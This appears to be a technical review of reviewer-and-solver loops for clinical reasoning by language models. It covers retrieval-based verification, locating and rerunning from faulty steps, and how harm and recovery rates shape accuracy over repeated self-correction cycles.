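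An ablation, which removes part of a system to measure its contribution, separates the effect of training the reviewer from that of the search tool. With Qwen2.5-7B as solver, a reviewer trained without the search tool brought accuracy to 69.6%, and one with the tool brought it to 70.5%. With AlphaMed as solver, the figures were 76.1% and 77.1%. These scores don't match those in the table, so only the differences within the ablation are informative. On a test of 1,273 questions, the search tool added 12 or 13 correct answers.

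Zhang and colleagues call the search essential for questions that go beyond the model's memory. That may be true, but licensing exams are a poor test of it because they mostly ask about established knowledge covered in the models' training data. Questions about a new drug warning or a hospital's own protocol would be a better test, though the collection that Med-TIV searches might not contain either.

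### One search for the whole trace

Med-PRM, the system that supplied the training data, is a process reward model that takes retrieved documents as input along with the trace. Yun and colleagues created its training labels by giving a large language model the question, the correct answer, the documents and the trace, and having it label each step as correct or incorrect. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict these labels without access to the correct answer.

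The retrieved documents work well when they directly contradict a step. In one example, step 5 of a trace contains the false claim that posterior urethral valves, which block the flow of urine in a fetus, can cause too much amniotic fluid. According to the retrieved text, they cause too little. Med-PRM gives the first four steps high scores and step 5 a much lower one. Reward models without the documents score step 5 fairly high.

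But Med-PRM searches only once per question and uses the same documents for every step. Its query is the question plus one complete trace. In training it uses a correct trace, but in use it picks one of the solver's attempts at random, and that attempt may be wrong. For the man with bladder cancer, a query built from the solver's trace would mention taxanes several times but never cisplatin.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.8% accuracy per attempt on MedQA. A majority vote raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it further to 78.2%. A version of Med-PRM trained without retrieval did better than reward models whose labels came from sampled completions, and retrieval improved it further, so both the labelling method and the retrieved documents seem to help.

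Yun and colleagues also compared the labels with experts' judgements of 180 steps from six questions. The correlation was 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For labels from sampled completions, it was at most 0.34 on hard questions. This supports the labelling method, although the labelling model could see the correct answer, as in VersaPRM.

On MedPRMBench, where Med-PRM had to accept or reject steps, it rejected most of the correct ones. A review loop depends on such decisions, whereas weighted voting only requires better traces to score higher than worse ones. Med-PRM's good results in voting therefore do not show that it could run a review loop.

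Zhang and colleagues tested Med-PRM with the same document collection and search engine as Med-TIV. With Qwen2.5-7B as the solver, Med-PRM scored 70.0% on MedQA, 5.3 points below Med-TIV. They criticise Med-PRM for searching only once, but the ablation suggests that repeated searching explains only a small part of the difference. Med-TIV also writes out an analysis before giving its verdict and was trained by a different method.

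### Fetching only what is missing

*VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) uses the reviewer before the solver writes anything. The reviewer, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, reads ten retrieved passages and keeps the relevant ones. If these don't contain enough to answer the question, it writes a new query for the missing fact, for up to three rounds of retrieval. The solver, Qwen2.5-7B, then drafts an answer from the passages the reviewer kept.

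The reviewer labels each claim in the draft as supported or unsupported by those passages. The solver receives the unsupported claims and revises its answer using only the same passages. The system stops when every claim is supported or it reaches the revision limit, and returns the latest draft, which can still contain unsupported claims if the limit was reached.

On 500 open-ended medical questions, VeReaFine covered more of the reference answers than Qwen2.5-7B alone. On questions about why a given answer is wrong, a measure of recall rose from 0.36 to 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 of a medical model with 32 billion parameters. On ordinary short-answer questions, it rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but the larger model scored 0.34.

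Qwen2.5-7B alone had no passages, no second model and no chance to revise, so adding any of these could explain the improvement. The competition allowed only three entries, and Phasook and colleagues note that they could not test retrieval without the reviewer. They also argue that another round of review cannot make an answer less factual, but they assume that the reviewer's corrections do no net harm, which an experiment would need to show.

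### More computation without more information

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *MedGuards* how much a system can gain without consulting outside sources. Their system checks clinical notes for errors. Two copies of a model separately judge whether a note contains an error, and if they disagree, a third reads their reasoning and confidence scores and decides. The same procedure then identifies the faulty sentence, and a final agent rewrites it.

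Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 58.9% of English notes correctly by itself and 71.3% within MedGuards, while GPT-4o mini went from 53.9% to 69.5%. Most of this improvement remained when simple voting replaced the third agent, with the two models reaching 69.3% and 65.3%. The gains were less consistent in other languages, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on Arabic notes with MedGuards than without it.

None of these runs used outside facts. So when a system that retrieves documents and also calls its models many times beats a single call by ten points, the documents may have contributed little to the gain.

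The system in *MedMMV* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about patients' notes and images. It generates several lines of reasoning and builds an evidence graph, a network of findings from the notes, the images and a web search. A detector checks each step against the graph and can trigger up to three revisions. The system then scores each line of reasoning on its evidence, its logic and how little repair it needed, and returns the one with the best score.

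| Version, with GPT-5 | Questions with images | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 67.9% | 32.4% |
| Full MedMMV | 73.6% | 39.5% |
| Without web search | 73.2% | 38.9% |
| Random choice among the lines of reasoning | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The web search adds about half a point. If the system makes its final choice at random, nearly the whole gain disappears, even though it still checks every line against the evidence and revises it. Revision alone therefore seems to improve accuracy very little. Removing the detector lowers the score on the image questions by about four points, so the checks do matter, but perhaps mainly because they help the system choose.

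Twenty-seven physicians rated MedMMV's answers as more truthful than GPT-5's (4.36 against 3.49 out of 5), though slightly less informative. The comparison is tilted towards MedMMV, which chose among several attempts while GPT-5 alone made only one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of retrieval from the effect of choosing among attempts. Their baseline of 35% for GPT-5 alone on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, also looks wrong, because Yun and colleagues report 80% for the older o4-mini. The subset or the scoring must differ.

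Even a perfect search would not fix some errors. According to *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, models can answer factual questions almost perfectly and still misapply the facts, for instance by treating improvement after a treatment as proof that the treatment worked. The paper's verifier checks whether the solver followed the rules for that kind of inference, such as requiring a comparison group. The whole system improved accuracy by up to 42 points without outside documents. However, its instructions supplied added information in another form, as decision rules for exactly the four kinds of question in the 80-item test.

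### When the search finds the wrong passage

Medical search often fails to find what a reviewer would need. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged the passages that a commonly used system retrieved for 200 questions. A passage counted as relevant if it contained at least one fact essential to a good answer. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages did, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together the passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts.

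These systems rank passages by how closely they resemble the query, and a close match can still be useless. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used some of them in its answer.

Kim and colleagues studied solvers, but a reviewer that used the same search engine and rejected every claim the retrieved passages did not support would reject about 59% of these essential facts, although all of them are true. VeReaFine's repeated queries should lower that figure, but some false alarms would remain because its two labels do not distinguish a false claim from a true claim without a source.

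Better queries help, but a wrong first guess can misdirect the search. Kim and colleagues had models reason about each case before searching, based the queries on that reasoning, and filtered out irrelevant passages. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus but none about ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. A reviewer that builds its query from the solver's trace could be misdirected in the same way, so it would be safer to search from the patient's findings and leave out the solver's conclusion.

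The strongest models benefit least from retrieval. On published diagnostic cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points, and the improved version still left it 1.0 point below its score without retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that such models have already learned most of what standard sources contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can mislead them. They recommend comparing any retrieval system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the test whenever the model, the search engine or the sources change.

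### When the guideline does not fit the patient

A passage can be accurate and on the right topic but not apply to the patient. The Cockcroft-Gault formula assumes a stable creatinine level. If the 80-year-old woman's kidneys had begun to fail the day before, a reviewer could find the formula, multiply by the 0.85 factor for women and approve a clearance that was still far too high.

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, try to make this kind of mismatch visible. Their system, VerClin, turns each guideline into a list of conditions and exclusions for its use, and the patient's conversation into a list of facts. An ordinary program then compares the two lists and marks each condition as established, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. A reviewer could use the same matching, though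 VerClin itself doesn't review finished answers.

The VerClin paper illustrates this with an invented patient, a man of 52 with chest tightness, a normal first blood test for heart damage, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. A model that weighs all the findings together might recommend sending him home because the blood test was normal. In VerClin, the test result doesn't affect the conditions for suspecting a blood clot in the lungs, so the guideline for such clots still applies.

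Keeping "unknown" separate from "contradicted" prevents a missing fact from counting as evidence against a guideline. But an exclusion whose status is unknown does not block the guideline, so VerClin could pass on advice that is unsafe in pregnancy when nobody has asked whether the patient is pregnant. A reviewer should send back that question before accepting the answer.

After the matching, language models acting as specialists judge whether each guideline suits the case. They rejected 13.0% to 20.1% of guidance written for other cases, depending on the test, and at most 1.1% of guidance written for the case itself. No clinician checked these decisions, so the figures measure how selective the models were, not how often they were right.

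Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with plain retrieval from the same guidelines, a comparison that most of the other studies lack. On a set of clinicians' questions, GPT-5.2 scored 46.9 alone at its high reasoning setting, 69.9 with plain retrieval and 74.4 with VerClin. Most of the gain came from access to the guidelines. On a set of medical reasoning and safety questions, VerClin and plain retrieval tied. The guidelines came from the benchmarks' reference and scoring material, and the researchers refined VerClin on failures from the same benchmarks, so both methods would probably help less in a hospital.

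Formal rules can also be used to check a conclusion directly. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) translates the findings in a radiology report into logical statements. A logic solver then tests whether the diagnosis agrees with rules drafted by GPT-5.2 from guidelines and corrected by clinicians. This can expose a diagnosis that the findings do not justify, but if the model misread the scan, the check relies on a false finding. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses fixed rules to check each step when a model assesses clinical trials for bias, a task for which guidelines already set out the decision path.

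### When the source is silent about an omission

Looking up each claim in a trace does not reveal what the trace left out. For example, if a trace diagnoses pneumonia and never considers a clot in the lungs, a search can confirm every sentence about pneumonia.

Retrieval can cause omissions. When the retrieved passages lacked an essential fact, Llama 3.1 8B included that fact in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models left out information they would otherwise have included. A reviewer that requires a source for every claim could well make such omissions more common.

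*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) organizes its review by disease rather than by sentence. Cao and Chen used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease to write a profile for each condition, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the evidence the diagnosis needs, the findings that count against it, similar diseases, critical tests and the conditions for closing the case. When a solver proposes a disease, VeriDx marks each item in its profile as satisfied, unresolved or violated.

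A solver that proposes a clot in the lungs, for example, has to address imaging, the severity of the risk and other causes of breathlessness. If the solver skips the imaging, VeriDx can report a missing test even though nothing in the trace is false. VeriDx can then add the test or delay the final diagnosis, and it removes a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact check of AI scribes' notes works in a similar way.

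Cao and Chen treat information that nobody has collected yet as unresolved, not as negative. Early in a case, when most results are still to come, a stricter reviewer would reject every reasonable first diagnosis. VeriDx depends on the solver naming the right disease, or one whose profile lists the right disease as a possible alternative. If the solver names neither, VeriDx never opens the profile that would have exposed the omission.

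## Revising the analysis and rerunning it from the faulty step

After the reviewer rejects an analysis, the solver can correct only the step that the reviewer named, keep the earlier steps and rerun everything from that step, or discard the whole analysis and start again from the patient's record. Developers of clinical systems have little direct evidence for choosing among these options, because nearly all the experiments on revision use mathematics or general reasoning questions.

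### Patching, rerunning and starting afresh

Fixing only one step often fails, as the creatinine trace shows. If the solver changes only step 4, halving the dose, step 3 still puts the clearance above the cut-off for the full dose, so the trace contradicts itself. If a second review catches the contradiction, the solver can resolve it by looking for a mistake in step 2 or by keeping its arithmetic and going back to the full dose.

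Correcting only step 2 doesn't work either. The clearance changes to 29.4, but step 3 still compares the old value, 34.6, with 30, and step 4 still follows from step 3. Steps 3 and 4 therefore have to be redone too. Rerunning from step 2 does this and keeps only the data extracted in step 1. Starting over also repeats the extraction, which adds little work here. Neither approach helps a solver that lacks knowledge of the factor of 0.85, unless the critique includes it.

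Patching only the faulty step is a cautious fix, and it is enough when no later step depends on that one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small detector flagged suspicious arithmetic in solutions to school problems, and the model recomputed only the flagged steps. This corrected about 21 of 178 real errors (11.8%). The detector also flagged 22 correct steps, all of which were still correct after the model recomputed them.

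*Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes a system that writes software integration pipelines. The system sends each error back to the step that produced it and then tests the result. If a repair made after a failed test run doesn't pass the test, the system restores the earlier version. This safeguard would suit any kind of revision, but a dosing recommendation can't be run in a test environment as software can, so a clinical loop would have to rely on its reviewer to compare the two versions.

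### What a wrong location costs

A rerun from a given step treats all the earlier steps as verified. If the reviewer names step 3 of the creatinine trace, the system keeps the figure of 34.6 and has the solver recheck whether it is above 30. Because 34.6 is above 30, the rerun ends in the full dose again, or in half a dose for an invented reason. If the reviewer names step 1, the solver extracts the same data, recalculates the clearance and has another chance to apply the factor. Restarting too early repeats some work but still lets the solver correct the error, which it can't do if the rerun starts after the faulty step.

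GPT-5.4's results on MedPRMBench give a rough idea of how often a rerun would start too early or too late. The estimate that put its strict rate at 46% also implies that its earliest objection comes too early in about 45% of faulty traces, and too late or never in 9%. Most of its wrong locations would therefore make the rerun repeat some correct steps but still redo the faulty one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B mostly flags errors well after the first one, so its reruns would probably keep the original error far more often.

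Keeping the early steps also saves fairly little work. In an average faulty trace from MedPRMBench, even a rerun that starts exactly at the first faulty step reuses only about two steps and rewrites more than seven. The saving is larger if the early steps include slow tool calls, but a system can avoid repeating those calls by storing their results, even if it redoes all the reasoning.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied the effect of restarting late in a solution to a competition mathematics problem. They took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 new endings from every cut. In the examples they show, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point in the solution and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives a similar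 example, in which a new ending generated from the first three-quarters of a wrong solution continued the same error.

Jeon and colleagues also found that the same instruction to change course worked much better as a new user message than as text inserted into the solver's own unfinished answer. When they inserted a phrase such as "Wait" or "Solve with a different way." into that answer, the solver did about as well as with no instruction. A review loop should probably deliver its critique as a new user message too.

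The closest experimental parallel to the creatinine case comes from Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Their system solves school mathematics problems in four stages: extract, set up, compute and format. They planted a wrong intermediate result and a wrong answer in the first stage's output, then varied how many of the later stages could see the original problem. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 120 problems:

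| Later stages that see the problem | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 21% |
| The first one | 70% | 53% |
| All three | 87% | 60% |

Letting the stages see the full message history instead did not fix this, because the history also contained the fault. An added inspector agent likewise needed to see the original problem. It changed no answers on either Qwen model without the problem, and accuracy on Qwen3-14B was 61 percentage points higher when the problem was included.

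A wrong earlier step can be worse than none. In a setup where all the later stages had access to the problem, Bu and colleagues replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line. Accuracy rose by 21 points for Phi-4 and 12.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, though the two Qwen models showed no clear difference. In a clinical loop, a solver that reruns step 3 should therefore be given the patient's record as well as the steps marked as verified. It could then recalculate the clearance even if the reviewer had wrongly passed step 2.

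### Whether knowing the location helps

The idea that locating errors is the main obstacle to correcting them goes back to Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake in each trace, if there was one. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five language models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of traces.

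Tyen and colleagues then gave the true location to a program, which handled the correction as follows:

1. Keep the steps before the mistake and delete the rest.
2. Have PaLM 2 write the deleted step again, with more randomness, up to eight times until it differs from the original.
3. Continue from the new step to a new answer.

For comparison, they also restarted from randomly chosen steps. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the true location and the second is for a random one.

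| Task | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% / 11.8% | 11.1% / 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% / 20.4% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% / 21.6% | 11.4% / 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% / 10.6% | 0% / 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% / 5.2% | 6.8% / 15.9% |

Rerunning from the true location of the mistake corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as rerunning from a random location, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Some right answers also became wrong, because a trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, which rewriting can then change. Tyen and colleagues also simulated less accurate locations and found that corrections outweighed this damage on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. None of their models or trained classifiers located mistakes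 that accurately overall.

Li reported nearly the opposite in January 2026. The experiment used 346 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, each of which went back to the model that had written it:

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
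| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

How often a model detected its errors did not predict how often it corrected them. Claude identified only 15 of its errors but corrected 43, so at least 28 of the corrections were to solutions it had not labelled wrong when asked. In those cases it presumably solved the problem again and happened to get it right. GPT-3.5 identified eight times as large a share of its errors as Claude did, but corrected a slightly smaller share.

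The hints named the step where the error was supposed to be. Li concludes that they hurt all three models, but the table shows that DeepSeek did better with them. That difference is only three solutions and could easily be chance. The small sample also undermines Li's other main claim, that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors because those errors are deeper. DeepSeek repaired 17% of its errors, but the 95% interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

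Tyen and colleagues used the true error locations, while Li's hints about location came from the model under test, and Li doesn't report how often they were right. A wrong hint could direct the model to a correct step and leave the real error uncorrected.

I think the treatment of the faulty text, a reader might object, is a minor detail by comparison.

The two set-ups probably aren't equivalent. The program deleted PaLM 2's mistake, and the model had to write something different in its place. In Li's set-up, correction starts from the problem and the complete wrong solution. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) offers some evidence that this difference matters. Removing a failed line of reasoning from an unfinished trace raised the model's chance of reaching the right answer by roughly 8% to 14%.

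Samanta and colleagues in effect combined the two designs. Their models located their own errors, as in Li's study, but the program then deleted the faulty step and everything after it, as in Tyen's. They used the answer key only to pick out wrong answers, and reported a "self-correction lift" of 15% to 31%. So the error locations a model identifies in its own work can be useful if the system deletes the error. The models were mostly newer and wrote one step at a time, which may also have helped. Larger models located their errors more precisely.

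A solver has much less to work with when it is told only that its answer is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models that their answers to four-option mathematics questions were wrong, but not why or where. Picking at random from the other three options would correct 33% of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37%, and GPT-4o matched chance, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%. The weaker models apparently often repeated the same wrong answer.

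Without any such message, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy barely changed. People without special expertise improved more on the same task, from 83% to 88% on average, when they revised their own answers.

### When most changed answers are wrong

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined the new answers models give when they change their original ones. They tested five models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1, on mathematics and science questions. The models either reviewed their own answers or debated in groups of three. In all 14 combinations with enough data, most of the new answers were wrong (53% to 94%).

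"Detection" in this study means only that the answer changed, which could happen by chance or because of a difference in format, without the model having found an error. The range therefore may not apply to revisions that follow a specific objection from a reviewer.

A high share of wrong revisions also doesn't lower accuracy by itself. Suppose a solver changes only wrong answers, and 80% of the new ones are wrong too. Accuracy still rises, because the other 20% are now right and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect the score. Revisions lower accuracy when they turn right answers into wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues put changes to right answers at under 2% of all changes, but their results don't fit that figure. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of them, about 43 to the right answer, but its accuracy fell by two percentage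 points, or about 12 answers. To lose 12 answers after gaining 43, it would have to make about 55 right answers wrong, which is over 40% of the changes. Unreadable answers, which the study kept below 6%, can't explain the whole gap between the two percentages.

Accuracy can rise even when most revisions are wrong, so their argument that more rounds of review can't improve it in that case doesn't hold either. In one of their debates, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers to competition mathematics problems were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They attribute part of the gain to majority voting among the three copies.

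### Harm rate and recovery rate

To predict whether revision will help, a developer needs one rate for answers that were right at first and another for those that were wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, defines them as follows:

harm rate = right answers damaged ÷ all answers that were right at first

recovery rate = wrong answers repaired ÷ all answers that were wrong at first

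If *A* is the share of answers that were right at first, the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had made much the same division in 2025, between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones.

Take 1,000 cases, of which the solver gets 900 right at first. A harm rate of 3% loses 27 of the 900, and a recovery rate of 25% gains 25 of the other 100. The loop leaves the hospital with two fewer correct answers than before, although it looks eight times as good at repairing as at damaging. The result depends heavily on the solver:

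| Right at first, of 1,000 | Damaged at 3% | Repaired at 25% | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 24 | 50 | +26 |
| 900 | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| 950 | 28.5 | 12.5 | −16 |

With these two rates, revision stops helping when the solver's accuracy passes 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.03), or about 89%. Zhang notes that a damaged answer may deserve more weight than a repaired one. If a hospital counts damaged answers double, the limit falls to about 81%.

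Zhang measured these changes in 29 open-weight models on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics, and questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Each model revised its own answers once, without new information. Four results illustrate the range:

| Model and test | Right at first | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
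| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, reading | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate. The larger one changes a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it has so many more right answers that it loses accuracy. Overall, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models in reading, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on the causal questions.

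The 25.5-point gain is probably not a fair measure of what revision can do. Bu and colleagues got 52% from the same Llama model on a harder version of the mathematics test, so something in the set-up, perhaps a short limit on answer length, seems to have lowered the first score of 17.4%. The second attempt may have corrected that problem as much as any errors in reasoning. Zhang found comparable problems elsewhere. OLMo 3 7B's accuracy did not change, but only because the program kept the first answer whenever the model did not clearly request a change.

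The wording of the request also affects both rates. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same reading answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch increased the number of correct answers lost by more than the number of wrong answers fixed. Critiques in a clinical loop should therefore identify a specific problem and avoid pressing the solver to change its answer.

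A reviewer reduces the harm rate by choosing which answers the solver revises. If it rejects 10% of right answers and the solver spoils 30% of those, the harm rate is 3%. Zhang tested a gate that takes less compute, a small classifier that predicts from the first answer whether revision will help. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on the causal questions, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether every gate was tested on questions outside its training data.

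### A clinical system that replans from the failed step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cite What You Explore*, built a clinical system, called BAR, that keeps verified work and restarts at the point of failure. It predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will develop a particular disease, such as heart failure or stroke, within 30, 90 or 365 days. To support the prediction, it searches a medical knowledge graph, a network that links diseases, drugs and other concepts by known relationships. It works as follows:

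1. A language model writes a plan. Each step contains a hypothesis and the evidence the model expects to find.
2. The model searches the graph and selects relationships that might support the hypothesis.
3. An ordinary program checks that each relationship has enough published support and doesn't repeat earlier evidence. The language model then judges whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.
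4. If the step passes, its evidence joins the record. If it fails, the system discards that step's evidence and the model rewrites the plan from there, leaving the earlier verified steps unchanged.
5. The search ends when it runs out of budget, stops finding better evidence or has collected enough. If the evidence is too weak, BAR returns a prediction based only on the patient's record.

The budget is larger for patients whose record alone gives an uncertain prediction, and failed steps count towards it.

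In one case, the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. BAR first found evidence that blood was pooling in the left atrium and clotting too easily. It then tried to link the pooling directly to a blocked artery in the brain, but that step had too little support. The revised plan kept the accepted evidence and added intermediate steps, in which a clot forms in the atrium and then travels from the heart, leading to a stroke.

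BAR avoids much of the difficulty of locating errors because it checks each step before starting the next, so a failed check identifies the faulty step. But if a faulty step passes, later replanning doesn't reopen it. If BAR's method were applied to the creatinine case and accepted 34.6 at step 2, no revision at step 3 or 4 could correct for the missing factor.

On two large sets of hospital records, BAR predicted disease better than the other systems Chen and colleagues tested. The main score, which is higher when a system ranks patients who later get the disease above the rest, was 19.5 for BAR and 16.2 for the next best system on one set, and 18.7 and 15.9 on the other. Removing verification lowered this score more than removing plan revision did. The scores apply only to the predictions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the full reasoning traces are medically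 correct.

The main ablation study compares BAR with and without plan revision, but not with a version that writes a whole new plan after each failure. No published study appears to compare rerunning from the faulty step with starting afresh in any clinical system. No other clinical pipeline seems to have a reviewer name the earliest faulty stage and then restart from there.

Outside medicine, reviewers can find the faulty step reasonably well. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a reviewer for systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. It identified the earliest faulty stage in 78% of 349 faulty runs that gave wrong answers. It is meant to show developers where to start debugging, so it doesn't rerun anything. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fuller procedure that keeps the verified steps,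 writes several new endings and accepts the best one only if it scores clearly higher than the original. Otherwise, the system gives no answer.

Non-clinical comparisons of partial and full reruns have given mixed results. Samanta and colleagues found that restarting from the located error, without an answer key, did as well as or better than methods that rewrite the whole response. Those methods also critique the answer differently, so the restart point may not be the only reason. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), regeneration guided by stored lessons from other problems corrected 46.6% of GPT-3.5's errors on hard school mathematics, compared with 10.5% for Reflexion, which refines its own answers repeatedly. Both methods used the answer key to choose what to revise. The stored lessons gave the first method information that Reflexion lacked, which could explain most of the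 difference.

A clinical comparison would not be hard to run. Researchers could have one reviewer judge the right and wrong traces of a single solver, then revise the rejected traces in all three ways, using equal computation for each. They would need to report each method's harm and recovery rates, and count separately the cases where the reviewer blamed a step later than the real error. Until someone does this, starting afresh with the critique, the patient's record and any stored tool results seems safer for a short trace, because the solver would have only a few correct steps, at most, to get right again.

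## What happens when the cycle is repeated

Harm and recovery rates describe a single revision, but a review loop may make many. If both rates stay constant across cycles, the loop's eventual accuracy can be calculated from them.

### A simple model

Let *a* be the accuracy before a cycle, *h* the harm rate and *r* the recovery rate. Accuracy after the cycle is

*a* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

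Accuracy stops moving at the level where, as with a single revision, damage and repair cancel out:

settling point = *r* ÷ (*r* + *h*)

Each cycle multiplies the distance to this point by 1 − *h* − *r*. With *h* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.25, accuracy settles at about 89%, and each cycle leaves 72% of the distance still to go:

| Cycles | Solver that starts at 70% | Solver that starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
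| 1 | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 88.6% | 89.5% |

Accuracy settles at the same level regardless of where it starts. A hospital that paid for the better solver would have lost nearly all of its advantage in accuracy by the tenth cycle.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. At 75% accuracy, a cycle helps only if *r* is more than three times *h*, and at 95%, *r* must be more than 19 times *h*. A cycle that damages more than one in 19 right answers at 95% accuracy would therefore lower accuracy even if it repaired every wrong answer.

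When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems in 2023, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. If it had continued to correct wrong answers and change right answers to wrong ones at constant rates, its accuracy would have settled at about 85%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it with eight older models on general questions. They measured both rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. With Llama 3 8B, they also varied the starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, and accuracy always converged to the same level. When they used the answer key to prevent right answers from being changed, which makes *h* zero, accuracy rose towards 100%.

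The experiment fits the formula unusually well because the model saw only its latest answer each time and every answer went through every round. A clinical loop differs on the second point because its reviewer decides which answers go through another round.

### Why the rates change

Even if the rates for each case stay fixed, the average rates can change from cycle to cycle, because the easy repairs come first. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. The solver has a 50% chance of repairing 15 of them in each cycle and no chance of repairing the other 15, perhaps because it lacks the factor of 0.85. The recovery rate is 25% in the first cycle, 17% in the second and 10% in the third. Accuracy can't rise above 85%, but someone who measured only the first cycle and assumed no damage would predict that it eventually reaches 100%.

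*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) shows this decline in agents that plan and run image-processing tools and try again after a failure. About 62% of tasks succeeded at the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. The second attempt therefore fixed about 21% of the remaining failures, the third 17%, and the next two about 8% each. After the third attempt, the agents mostly repeated earlier plans with small changes. These success rates are cumulative, so they can't fall with more attempts, but accuracy in a review loop can.

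In Li's mathematics experiment, the recovery rate fell unevenly across models. DeepSeek stopped improving after one round of reflection, while GPT-3.5 and Claude improved through the third.

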